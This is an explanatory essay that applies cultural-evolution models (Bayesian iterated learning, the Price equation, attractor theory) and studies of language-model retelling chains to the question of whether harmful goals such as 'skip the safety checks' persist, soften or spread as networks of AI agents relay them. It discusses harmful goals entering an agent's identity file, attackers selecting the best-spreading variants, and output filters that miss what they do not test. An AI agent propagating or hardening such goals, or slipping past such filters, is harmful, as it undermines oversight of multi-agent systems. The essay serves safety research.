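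Saral and colleagues predicted that participants with coloured plants would pay less attention to scores when choosing a teacher. Instead, these participants chose the highest scorer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for those with grey plants. People in the chains that failed to improve were therefore at least as likely to choose successful teachers. But they tried a narrower range of solutions, and even their new attempts stayed closer to the old ones.

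Solutions from separate coloured chains also resembled one another more than solutions from separate grey chains did. The chains had no contact, so the resemblance must come from something the participants shared, not from copying. This fits Sperber's account well.

The experiment is limited as a test of retelling because participants also worked on the problem themselves for six rounds, so it doesn't measure how much each person reconstructed from the advice. The chains were also short, at four generations, and the difference in improvement between the two kinds of chain was only just statistically significant. Still, the result shows that shared expectations can keep a population at a poor solution even when its members are trying to do well and learning from the best performers available. If trained values work in a similar way, whether that helps depends on what the training made attractive.

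### Learners who start with expectations

Sperber's theory is stated mostly in words, but research on language provides a mathematical version of part of it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of learners who each learn from the previous one. Each learner has a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers before seeing any evidence. *Model 16*, part of a tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, explains that the prior can represent expectations that are innate, learned from the culture or simply attractive to the mind.

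The learner receives some data d and updates the prior by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h, the updated probability, or posterior, is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d),

where p(h) is the prior probability of h, p(d | h) is the chance of getting this data if h is true, and p(d) is the overall chance of getting it. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 30% gets picked 30% of the time. It produces new data from that hypothesis and passes the data on. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner does this, the chain converges to the prior. Whatever the first learner believed, the chance that a learner far down the line holds a given hypothesis is just the probability that the prior gave it.

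A relayed goal makes a small example. Suppose a message can have a harmful or a benign reading, and every agent starts with a prior of 0.1 on the harmful one. An agent writes a message that reflects its own reading 80% of the time and points the other way 20% of the time. A receiver that gets a harmful-looking message gives the harmful reading a posterior of

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.308.

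For a benign-looking message, the figure is 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027. If the sender holds the harmful reading, the receiver gets a harmful-looking message with probability 0.8 and a benign-looking one with probability 0.2. The chance that the receiver also ends up with the harmful reading is therefore

0.8 × 0.308 + 0.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.25.

So three quarters of harmful goals turn benign in a single hop. If the sender instead holds the benign reading, the receiver ends up with the harmful one with probability 0.2 × 0.308 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.083.

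These two probabilities determine the rest of the chain. After n hops from a harmful start, the chance of a harmful reading is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.168ⁿ, where 0.168 is the difference between the two probabilities before rounding. The table also shows the results if messages are right 99% of the time.

| Hops | Harmful start, messages 80% right | Benign start, messages 80% right | Harmful start, messages 99% right |
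|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 8% | 91% |
| 2 | 13% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Long run | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The chain levels off at 10% because losses and gains balance there. If one agent in ten has the harmful reading, a quarter of those agents pass it on and about 8% of the others produce it afresh, which comes to one in ten again.

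Clearer messages slow the chain down but don't change where it ends up. When messages are right 99% of the time, 40% of chains that start harmful are still harmful after ten hops, even though every receiver leans heavily toward the benign reading. When messages are forwarded exactly and leave no room for doubt, the prior has no effect and the chain never moves. The replicator view therefore fits into the model as the limit in which copying is so faithful that attraction becomes too slow to matter. Claidière and Sperber suggest uniting the two theories in much the same way.

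There is some evidence that people behave like these learners. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes experiments in which each person in a chain learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever the first relationship was, the chains moved toward ones that people find natural, such as a straight line going up. In the paper's main experiment, AI models took turns describing and drawing pictures, and those chains also drifted to stock images.

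Convergence to the prior depends on learners choosing each reading in proportion to its posterior probability. Some learners might always choose the likelier reading instead. In the example where messages are right 80% of the time, even a harmful-looking message gives the harmful reading only a 31% probability, so these learners always choose the benign one, and the harmful goal disappears at the first hop and never returns.

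But the outcome changes if the messages are 95% right. A harmful-looking message now gives the harmful reading a posterior of 68%, so receivers adopt whichever reading each message suggests. One message in twenty still misleads, equally often in each direction, and in the long run half the agents hold the harmful reading. A prior of 0.1 can therefore lead to 0%, 10% or 50% of agents holding the harmful reading, depending on how clear the messages are and how receivers choose. It isn't obvious which kind of learner an agent resembles. A language model can be set to sample more freely or to stick to the most likely next word, but choosing words is not the same as choosing how to read a goal.

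The convergence result also assumes that each learner has one teacher and that everyone has the same prior. The outcome can depend on more than the prior when learners have several teachers, or when they get evidence from the world as well as from each other, as agents with tools often do.

### Trained values in the role of the prior

For AI agents, trained values would serve as the prior. Fine-tuning would make an agent more likely to settle on a benign reading of a goal before it had looked closely at the message. Relayed goals would then drift toward milder versions, as the attraction view predicts for the factory. Vague goals would drift much faster than explicit ones, because a receiver relies more on its expectations when the message is vague.

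Even if all this is right, a prior of 0.1 leaves 10% of readings harmful in the long run. In a network of a thousand agents, about a hundred would hold the harmful reading at any time, though which hundred would change as some agents lost it and others produced it. The model also predicts that about one benign message in twelve would turn harmful at the first hop, even in a network that no attacker had touched. Further relaying would not reduce the 10% share. Reducing it would require training that lowers the prior. With a prior of 0.01 and messages that are still 80% right, the long-run share would fall to 1%.

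The weakest part of the comparison is its treatment of the prior. In the mathematics, the prior concerns what the learner concludes from the evidence. Safety training may have little effect on that, or may even make a model more likely to infer the harmful reading, because a model that has learned to recognize harmful requests may be quicker to see what "skip the checks" really means. Such a model would understand the goal but decline to pursue it, so its prior on the harmful reading could be high while its willingness to act was close to zero. The mathematics doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every learner accepts some version of the idea and passes it on.

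The mathematics also keeps the prior fixed, but an agent's expectations come partly from its files, which it can rewrite. Claidière and Sperber note that culture produces some of the factors that shape it, such as literacy. Similarly, a harmful goal that gets into an identity file such as SOUL.md becomes one of the expectations that shape how the agent reads its next message. If this raised the prior from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent would read a harmful-looking message as harmful 80% of the time instead of 31%. Training would then keep relayed goals benign only if it influenced how the agent reads messages more than the file did.

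## Refusing an idea and changing it: where the two views part

The phrase "attractors that filter ideas" combines two mechanisms. An attractor affects what an idea turns into as agents retell it, while a filter affects how many agents end up with it. The models described so far mostly cover one or the other. The Bayesian chains track changes in content, and the condition k > 1/p is about the number of carriers. The error threshold combines spreading with miscopying, but it treats every change as a loss, whether the change makes a goal milder or harsher.

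In the factory example, the purchasing agent's refusal and the inspection agent's milder wording both reduce the average harmfulness of the circulating messages. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, splits this reduction into the part due to refusal and the part due to rewording.

### The Price equation

Give each version of a goal a score z for how harmful it is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the full harmful goal. Let w be the number of new hosts that a carrier's version gains, and W the average of w over all carriers. Let Δz be the difference between the score of a new host's version and the score of the version it came from. From one generation of hosts to the next,

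change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w Δz)/W.

E means the average over the current carriers. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is negative when harmful versions gain fewer hosts than mild ones.

Each carrier contributes w new hosts with a score of z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/W. Subtracting the old average gives the two terms above. The equation therefore holds for any data, but it describes a change that has already happened and does not predict the next one.

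The first term, the covariance, measures filtering. When the purchasing agent refuses, it lowers w for whoever sent the message. Refusals count as filtering only if they fall more heavily on harmful versions than on mild ones, so an agent that is too busy to pass anything on leaves the covariance at zero. The second term measures reshaping. The inspection agent's rewording makes Δz negative and doesn't change w. Because w also appears in this term, softening a popular version lowers the average more than softening one that few agents pass on.

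To use the equation, a researcher needs a score for every version and a record of who influenced whom. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, doubts that human conversation usually allows such a record. When two people work out a theory by arguing, they influence each other repeatedly, so neither is simply the source. Agents' message logs help a great deal, but the same difficulty arises when two agents negotiate a goal over many turns or when one writes a post after reading a hundred others.

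### Two routes to the same average

Suppose 100 agents carry a harsh version of a goal (z = 1) and 100 carry a mild version (z = 0). Their average score is 0.5.

With filtering alone, receivers often refuse the harsh version, so each harsh carrier gains 1 new host and each mild carrier gains 3. The average gain, W, is 2. The average of w × z is 0.5, since only the harsh half has a score above zero, so the covariance is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. Dividing by W gives −0.25, so the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

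With reshaping alone, every carrier gains 2 new hosts, so the covariance is zero, but agents that receive the harsh version soften it to 0.5. Half the carriers have a Δz of −0.5, so E(w Δz) is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Dividing by W gives −0.25, so the average again falls to 0.25.

The table extends both cases to later hops, counting only the newest hosts at each hop and assuming that receivers halve the score each time they reshape the idea.

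| Hop | Filtering: average score | Filtering: hosts with the full harsh version | Reshaping: average score | Reshaping: harshest version left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 of 200 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 100 of 400 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 100 of 2,800 | 0.06 | 0.125 |

By the third hop, filtering has produced the lower average, but 100 agents still carry the harsh goal at full strength, while none do with reshaping. If a single agent can cause the harm by disabling one alarm, the filtered population is more dangerous.

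The harsh lineage can also recover. If the goal then reaches agents that favour the harsh version by three to one, that version is back to half of all new hosts after three more hops. In the reshaped population, no harsh version remains for them to favour unless some receiver makes the goal harsher again.

Filtering ends a harsh lineage if refusals are frequent enough. Suppose each harsh carrier gains half a new host on average and each mild carrier gains one and a half. The average score changes exactly as it does in the table, but the number of harsh carriers now halves at every hop. Dividing by W removes the overall rate of spread, so the average score can't show whether the goal is dying out or becoming a smaller share of a growing population.

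Reshaping erodes a harsh goal only if nearly every receiver softens it. Suppose instead that half the agents receiving the harsh version make it completely mild and the other half keep it unchanged. Δz for harsh carriers still averages −0.5, and the average score still goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. But 100 harsh carriers produce 100 new harsh carriers at every hop, just as they do under filtering. An experiment that reports only the average softening can't distinguish this case from one where nearly every receiver softens the goal.

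### When the two terms pull against each other

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five in the generation before, and tracked how unpredictable the songs' notes were. In the first run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, elaborate songs brought prestige and more learners, but the learners forgot so many of the difficult parts that songs became simpler anyway. The three curves of declining unpredictability look almost identical, though selection caused the decline in the first run, was absent in the second and opposed the decline in the third.

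The same could happen with goals. In this example, half the agents again start with the harsh version. It gains 3 hosts for every 1 the mild version gains, but receivers soften it to 0.5. The first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.375, so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Anyone watching the average would see harm declining, although agents spread the harsh version three times as readily. If receivers softened it only to about 0.67, the terms would cancel and the average wouldn't change.

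People do draw the wrong conclusion from such curves. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, mentions a study that attributed the spread of regular English past tenses to selection. Its data showed only that the regular forms had become more common, which could equally have happened because speakers regularized the verbs they learned.

Transmission chains avoid the problem by holding the selection term at zero. Each participant has exactly one successor, so w is the same for every version and only reshaping can change the average. Nettle takes the large, systematic changes in such chains as a sign that reshaping causes much of the change in human culture. That inference needs care, because an experiment that excludes selection can't show how strong selection is elsewhere. In addition, if a language model in a chain refuses to retell a text, the experiment may pass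 the refusal on as the next text, which makes filtering look like drastic rewording.

Some experiments measure both refusal and change. Nettle describes one by Eriksson and Coultas on disgusting stories, which recorded how people changed a story and which of several stories they chose to read. Both the changes and the choices favoured disgust. An equivalent experiment with agents would let each one decide whether to pass a goal on as well as how to word it.

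### Strong attractors can leave the choice to selection

Sperber and Atran had argued that people change ideas so much, and so consistently, that selection between versions matters little. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted that people change ideas this way but showed that selection can still matter.

In the model, a belief is a number x between 0 and 1, with an attractor at each end. For example, people can think of the Moon as a conscious being (x = 0) or a big rock (x = 1). Mixtures, such as a Moon whose colour depends partly on its mood and partly on the laws of light, are possible but hard to keep in mind. When learners meet a belief, they infer something closer to 0 if it is below a dividing line m and something closer to 1 if it is above m. Selection is weak by comparison, because learners are only slightly more likely to learn from someone with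 a high x, with a weight of 1 + sx.

Henrich and Boyd analysed this with the Price equation. Attraction dominates at first and the population splits into two clusters. Once nearly everyone is at 0 or 1, there is little left to reshape, and the share p of people near 1 changes according to the formula for competing replicators:

change in p = p(w₁ − W)/W,

where w₁ is the average weight of those near 1. The weak force then decides the outcome, and everyone ends up at 1. In their simulation, each retelling removed half of the remaining distance to an attractor, s was 0.05 and m was 0.6. At those rates, beliefs lose about 97% of their distance from the nearest end in five rounds, while selection needs roughly 70 rounds to bring 95% of the population to the favoured end.

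This matters for safety training because a goal might have more than one stable version. If "cut costs where it is safe" and "skip the safety checks" are both attractors, vague messages will drift to one or the other, and the unsafe version could take over the whole network if it spreads even slightly more easily. Training that creates the safe attractor would not be enough if it left the unsafe one in place.

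Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a belief above the line always moves up, so nothing crosses between the clusters once they have formed. Sperber had described attraction as probabilistic, with some changes more likely than others. Claidière and Sperber argued that when attraction works this way, both forces affect the final outcome.

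To see how much difference this makes, suppose that at each hop 10% of harsh copies turn mild and 1% of mild copies turn harsh.

| Hosts gained by the harsh version, relative to the mild one | Long-run harsh share if versions never cross | Long-run harsh share if they do |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Stays where it started | 9% |
| 5% more | 100% | 14% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 80% |

Any advantage decides which version wins if there is no crossing, but with crossing, a 5% advantage raises the harsh share only from 9% to 14%. The harsh version then needs a large advantage to become dominant. The reply therefore seems right for agents that sample their words and sometimes read a message in an unlikely way. Henrich and Boyd's result is still a good guide where crossings are very rare.

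One of their two further arguments for selection was that conformity can make up for inaccurate copying. When everyone starts with the same belief and learners misread each person they observe 20% of the time, observing ten people and adopting what seems to be the majority belief cuts the population's error rate to about 2%. Later theory has weakened this argument. According to Morgan, cognitive biases can greatly reduce conformity's power to maintain traditions.

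The other argument concerned skills that learners usually copy badly. Suppose that N learners all copy the most skilled person, that a typical copy is worse by an amount α, and that copies vary at random with a spread of β. Average skill then changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

per round, which is positive when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If the typical loss is five times the spread, fewer than one copy in a hundred improves on the original, yet skill rises once there are more than about 83 learners.

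If we replace "skill" with "harshness", a goal could become harsher across a large network even though almost every agent softened it. This would require every agent to learn from the harshest version available, which is an extreme assumption for a network left to itself. The assumption is less extreme when an attacker chooses the versions, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did when they bred new ideas from those that had spread best.

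### Selection as one kind of attraction

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) puts the two forces in one model instead of treating them as rivals. It represents a population as a grid that gives, for each version of an idea, how many new items of that version and of every other version one existing item produces. Selection is the special case in which versions produce almost only copies of themselves.

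Their example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In an imaginary community, each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which suits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". The population settles at 86% "day-ta" and 14% "dar-ta". Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so the difference comes entirely from conversion.

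In this scheme, an attractor is any version of an idea whose share tends to grow, for whatever reason. The phrase "attractors that filter" is then consistent, but it also covers a harmful goal that spreads because agents keep forwarding it. The narrower meaning, a version that retellings move toward, is more useful for asking what safety training does.

In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) tested whether reshaping alone can keep a culture stable. They simulated 100 items as points in a square and replaced all of them at each step. When new items tended to land nearer the centre than the ones they came from, the population gathered there and stayed, even though copying was inaccurate and no item was more likely than another to be chosen. With accurate copying but no selection, the population was less stable over long periods, because small random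 errors added up and made it drift.

In another version, each item was either pulled toward the centre or copied with random error. More accurate copying held the population more firmly at the centre, because items that had reached it were less likely to stray. This is compatible with the Bayesian chains, in which clearer messages slow convergence and exact forwarding stops it, because Acerbi and colleagues gave every item away from the outermost edge some chance of being pulled inward at each step. An agent that always forwards the text exactly never pulls it inward, so their result applies to agents that sometimes paraphrase and sometimes copy.

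Acerbi and colleagues also found two ways to tell selection from reshaping when a population starts far from its resting point. Under selection, new items differ from their sources by about the same amount throughout, whereas under reshaping the difference starts large and shrinks. Selection also works faster in larger populations, because they are more likely to contain a good variant to choose, while population size makes no difference to reshaping. Selection also worked better in larger populations in Mesoudi's simulations. Researchers could test for both differences in networks of agents by comparing each message with its source and by giving the same goal to groups of ten and a thousand agents.

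Neither side has shown that one force dominates in general, and *Cultural Selection* (2024) defends explanations that combine them. Mesoudi adds that the same mental tendencies may drive both. A trained dislike of harm could lead one agent to refuse a goal and another to soften it, so even an accurate measurement of the two terms wouldn't show how many different values were involved.

### What the evidence has to settle

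One disputed point is whether fine-tuning moves the attractor. If it does, models that differ only in their fine-tuning should turn the same text into different versions. If they all produce the same version, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as pretraining or the effects of summarizing.

There is some reason to expect training to have unintended effects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to training itself. They treated a model's possible replies as the population and the change in each reply's probability as w. A trait that tends to accompany high-scoring replies becomes more common even if the scoring ignores it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely accounted for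 changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. So training for different purposes might also shift which version of a goal a model tends to produce, though they didn't test retelling.

It is also unclear whether harmful content changes more than benign content. Retelling removes detail from almost everything. If a plan to disable an alarm loses half its steps after five retellings, and a recipe of the same length does too, trained values aren't needed to explain the loss. A larger change in the harmful text than in a matched harmless one, or a change specifically toward safety, would be evidence that trained values have an effect.

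The dispute about filtering is over what causes agents to refuse ideas. Trained values, standing instructions and a heavy workload can all lower w, but an attacker can remove some of these more easily than others.

When an agent or its software forwards a goal word for word, Δz is zero for the text, and only refusals can reduce its share. An agent might still carry out a milder version than the text calls for, but the next agent receives the original wording, so any softening starts over at each hop and never accumulates.

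## Whether fine-tuning changes where chains of language models converge

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning moves an attractor is to run the same chain with a model before and after fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues did this with two models, as part of a larger experiment on how ordinary human writing changes as language models retell it. They used a method they had devised for locating an attractor.

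### Twenty texts and fifty hops

The team started with five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. They passed each text down chains that used one of six fine-tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, and the 8B and 70B sizes of Llama 3. All six are now far behind the best models. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Five runs of each combination of text, model and task, with 50 hops per chain, produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

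Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the emotional charge of the words. Difficulty is an estimate of how many years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

In one of the comments, a Vietnam veteran called a former friend an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 hops through GPT-3.5, the chain that continued the text had produced a tribute to a dead friend, and the chain that took inspiration from it had produced praise for authentic relationships. The rephrasing chain's text no longer contained the name-calling, but the writer was still ending the friendship and accusing the other man of arrogance and insincerity.

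### Locating an attractor with a straight line

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the score of the final text against the score of the initial one and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial.

The slope s is the share of a difference between starting texts that remains after 50 hops. If s is 0.2, two texts that start 0.5 apart end 0.1 apart on average. The attractor is the score that the line leaves unchanged. Setting final and initial both equal to x gives x = I + sx, so

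x = I/(1 − s).

The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. At a strength of 0, differences between texts persist in full, and at a strength of 1, the starting score has no effect on the final score.

Suppose I = 0.02 and s = 0.2 for toxicity. The attractor is then at 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 and has a strength of 0.8. A very abusive text with a score of 0.9 falls to 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.2 after 50 hops. Applying the formula again gives 0.06 after 100 hops and 0.032 after 150. The last two figures are extrapolations, since the real chains stopped at 50 hops. As a check, the team fitted lines to only the first ten hops and found that the chains later shifted toward the predicted attractors.

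Every combination tested had an attractor by this definition, but the method could not have found more than one, because a straight line can have only one attractor even if the texts gather in two places. Positivity scores in the Llama 3 chains did split into two clusters. If, for example, half of a set of chains ended at +0.9 and half at −0.9 regardless of how they began, the line would be flat and would put a full-strength attractor at zero, where there were no texts. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing can also settle into alternation between two versions. This objection applies less to toxicity, because its scores formed a single narrow peak.

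A high strength can also result from the loss of the original text. In the continuation task, each model passed on only its own addition, so no model from the second hop on had seen the original. The starting text will therefore have little effect on what the chain later writes, whatever that is.

### Where the chains went

Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero, and it had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Freer tasks also had stronger attractors. The team's 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true difference with 95% probability under their statistical model, all exclude zero:

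| Comparison | Difference in attractor strength |
|---|---|
| Toxicity over positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity over difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity over length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Taking inspiration over rephrasing | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Continuing over taking inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Continuing over rephrasing | 0.22 to 0.42 |

These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, so the team also asked Llama 3 8B to change a text by amounts ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length. An agent that has to turn a goal into a plan should therefore impose more of its own tendencies than one that only has to reword the goal.

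The first hop predicted the rest of the chain poorly. With one of the starting texts, Mistral-7B's first reply was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine hops the Llama chain was much less toxic than the Mistral chain. A developer who compared only first replies could therefore pick the wrong model for a job that involves many retellings.

When Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B shared a chain, the attractor often lay between the positions each model had on its own, but not always. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding more models or languages to translation chains often made the distortion worse.

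The six models, from three companies, had nearly the same toxicity attractor. The credible intervals for the differences between models all fall within 0.01 of zero. Either the companies' fine-tuning had the same effect, or the similarity comes from something the models shared before fine-tuning.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Perez and colleagues tested these explanations on the base (pretrained only) and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty, so chains of tuned models converged on shorter, harder texts. It hardly moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity. Tuning also seemed to strengthen the pull toward the toxicity attractor and weaken the pull toward the difficulty attractor.

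In an invented example of a stronger pull toward the same attractor, the tuned model follows the earlier line, with s = 0.2 and an attractor at 0.025, while the base model has the same attractor but s = 0.4.

| Hops | Toxicity, base model | Toxicity, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Both chains converge toward the same score, and fine-tuning only makes them converge faster. The difference in speed could still matter a great deal in practice, because agents may relay a message five times rather than 150.

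The team's explanation is that the base models were already close to what people want on toxicity, perhaps because the developers had cleaned the pretraining data. Fine-tuning then strengthened the pull where people's preferences are strong and uniform, as they are about abuse. It weakened the data's pull on difficulty, where preferences vary.

This is plausible, but a toxicity score can't go below zero. If the base model's attractor is already at about 0.01, fine-tuning can hardly lower it, even if it changes the model a lot. The base models may not be a clean baseline either. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from text that other language models wrote. Some of the mildness that seems to come from pretraining could then come from other companies' fine-tuning, passed on through that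 text. Base models also haven't been trained to follow instructions, so a difference in attractor strength might partly reflect how well each version did the task.

The evidence on toxicity is also limited. It covers two pairs of models, and only the five social media comments were chosen to span the range of toxicity, so a few texts largely determine the slope. A repeat with 100 starting texts gave similar results, though only for the tuned Llama 3 8B. The comparison is fair evidence that fine-tuning can move an attractor, because the attractors for length and difficulty moved, but it is weaker evidence that safety training brings chains to polite language.

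### Retellings that keep the threats

A polite language model can still strongly favor negative information. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarize stories from five earlier experiments on people, then summarize its own summaries. They used the version of 9 January 2023, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned on human feedback.

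In a story about a flight to Australia, the share of negative details that survived was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. The model also mostly interpreted ambiguous details negatively, as people had. In one, a man takes an old woman's bag and might be helping or robbing her. The largest effect came from a consumer report on running shoes and similar products. Warnings of danger, such as a strap that could cause sprained ankles, had a survival rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. Merely unpleasant facts, such as a fabric that smells if unwashed, survived only slightly more often than neutral ones.

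Most of the change happened at the first step, after which the story was fairly stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attributed the model's preferences to its training text, which was mostly written by people, who tend to pass on threats, gossip and stereotypes. They warned that their results might not apply to later models, but thought most of these biases would persist because developers were unlikely to consider them harmful and train against them.

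The results don't contradict those of Perez and colleagues. A warning about sprained ankles isn't rude, so the text's toxicity score would be close to zero whether or not the warning survived. But the results count against the idea that fine-tuned models make everything they retell more benign. In the factory example, "even by skipping safety checks" is the alarming part of the message, and an agent asked for a summary might well keep it for that reason. The agent might also turn the instruction into a warning, which experiments with stories and product reports can't test.

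More recent summaries often reduce anger but sometimes add fear. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of angry articles toned down the anger 51–63% of the time, depending on the topic. On immigration, summaries introduced fear for 22% of the articles that had none and reduced it for only 17% of those that expressed it. The figures for crime were nearly even, at 18% and 17%. Fear increased mostly because the summaries condensed claims and weakened the hedges around them. These were single summaries rather than chains, so it isn't clear whether fear would keep increasing with repeated summarization.

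Models can also tone down positive text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that when somewhat older models summarized Amazon reviews, their most common change of tone was from positive to neutral. A general preference for neutral prose would make abuse milder even in a model with no particular aversion to harm.

### What a chain reveals about a model's expectations

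If these tendencies come from training text, chains should also reveal a model's expectations about subjects unrelated to emotion. Zhu and Griffiths tested this on GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), relying on the theorem that chains of Bayesian learners converge to the learners' prior. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the model's answer, and they asked again about a man of that age. After enough rounds, the answers should reflect only the model's expectations about human lifespans.

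Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. Answers about lifespans settled after about two rounds and answers about film earnings after about eleven. The results looked much like people's, though the researchers often had to compare graphs by eye. In a coin-flipping task, for example, GPT-4's estimates drifted toward coins that nearly always land the same way, as people's do. GPT-4 is a fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show which stage of training its expectations came from.

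Ren, Guo and colleagues found in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) that changing a model's expectations changed what the chain converged on. Each copy of the model received examples of which objects switched on a light, inferred a rule, and wrote new examples for the next copy. The team renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the instructions, "Turn off the screen after the experiment." This made the models more likely to guess that the screen didn't switch on the light. The chains amplified this guess, and did so more readily when the examples gave weaker evidence about the rule. With Claude 3 Haiku, nine chains in ten ended up with it.

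The weights were the same throughout, so a single sentence in the instructions was enough to change where the chains ended up. A chain's endpoint is therefore weaker evidence about the model's training. Perez and colleagues gave all their models the same bare instructions, which makes their comparison cleaner than most, but agents in practical use have long instructions and files full of notes.

Ren and colleagues also added a filter, an outside program that checked the proposed rule against the original eight examples after each round, and the model then revised the rule. For an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rules explained 7.7 of the eight examples on average, compared with 4.8 without the check. The check did not remove the belief about the screen, because that belief was consistent with the examples. In chains of Claude 3 Haiku, the belief was just as common with the check as without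 it. Similarly, a filter that catches explicit violations would not stop an attractor from influencing whatever the filter doesn't test.

Unlike Zhu and Griffiths, they assume that each model settles on the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling among several. They prove that the chain then ends at a peak of the prior, so a slight preference can become a near certainty. If that describes agents, a small shift from fine-tuning, whether away from harmful goals or toward them, could have a large effect after many hops.

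### A newer model relays news and feelings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains with Gemini 3 Flash, a model much closer to the current frontier. At each of 100 hops, the model received a text from "an AI agent" and had to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains for each starting text.

Some of their results are clear examples of attraction. Ten passages about artificial sweeteners made the same points with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the averages for the tentative half and the confident half started 3.06 points apart and finished 0.25 apart, near 4.4. Treating these averages as points on Perez and colleagues' line gives a slope of about 0.08 and an attraction strength of about 0.92. Tentative passages became firmer and overconfident ones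 softer, so loss of detail alone can't explain the movement.

Emotions were more resistant to change. Five versions of a post about leaving a job each expressed a different emotion, and another language model judged which emotion was dominant later in the chain. At the end of the chain, Gemini also rewrote the post for a human reader.

| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 hops | Still dominant after the rewrite for a human |
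|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger became somewhat less negative along the chain but rarely turned into anything else, while disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety. A general pull toward pleasantness would have removed both. A single request to write for a person then changed anxiety more than 100 hops between agents had. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the request activates training to be helpful, which the model treats as being positive. They had no untuned version for comparison, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a trained tendency can have a strong effect when a model addresses people and almost no effect when it addresses other agents.

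Their news story about a library renovation raises a different worry, that qualifications get lost. About nine of its 26 facts survived, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The name of the city always survived. Hedges and qualified claims disappeared first, half of them after a single hop. If agents treat the qualification in "cut costs where it is safe" the same way, the goal will reach the end of the chain as "cut costs". An agent might take more care over a condition attached to an order than over a hedge in a news report, but the safe wording could still be lost.

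### Polite harm

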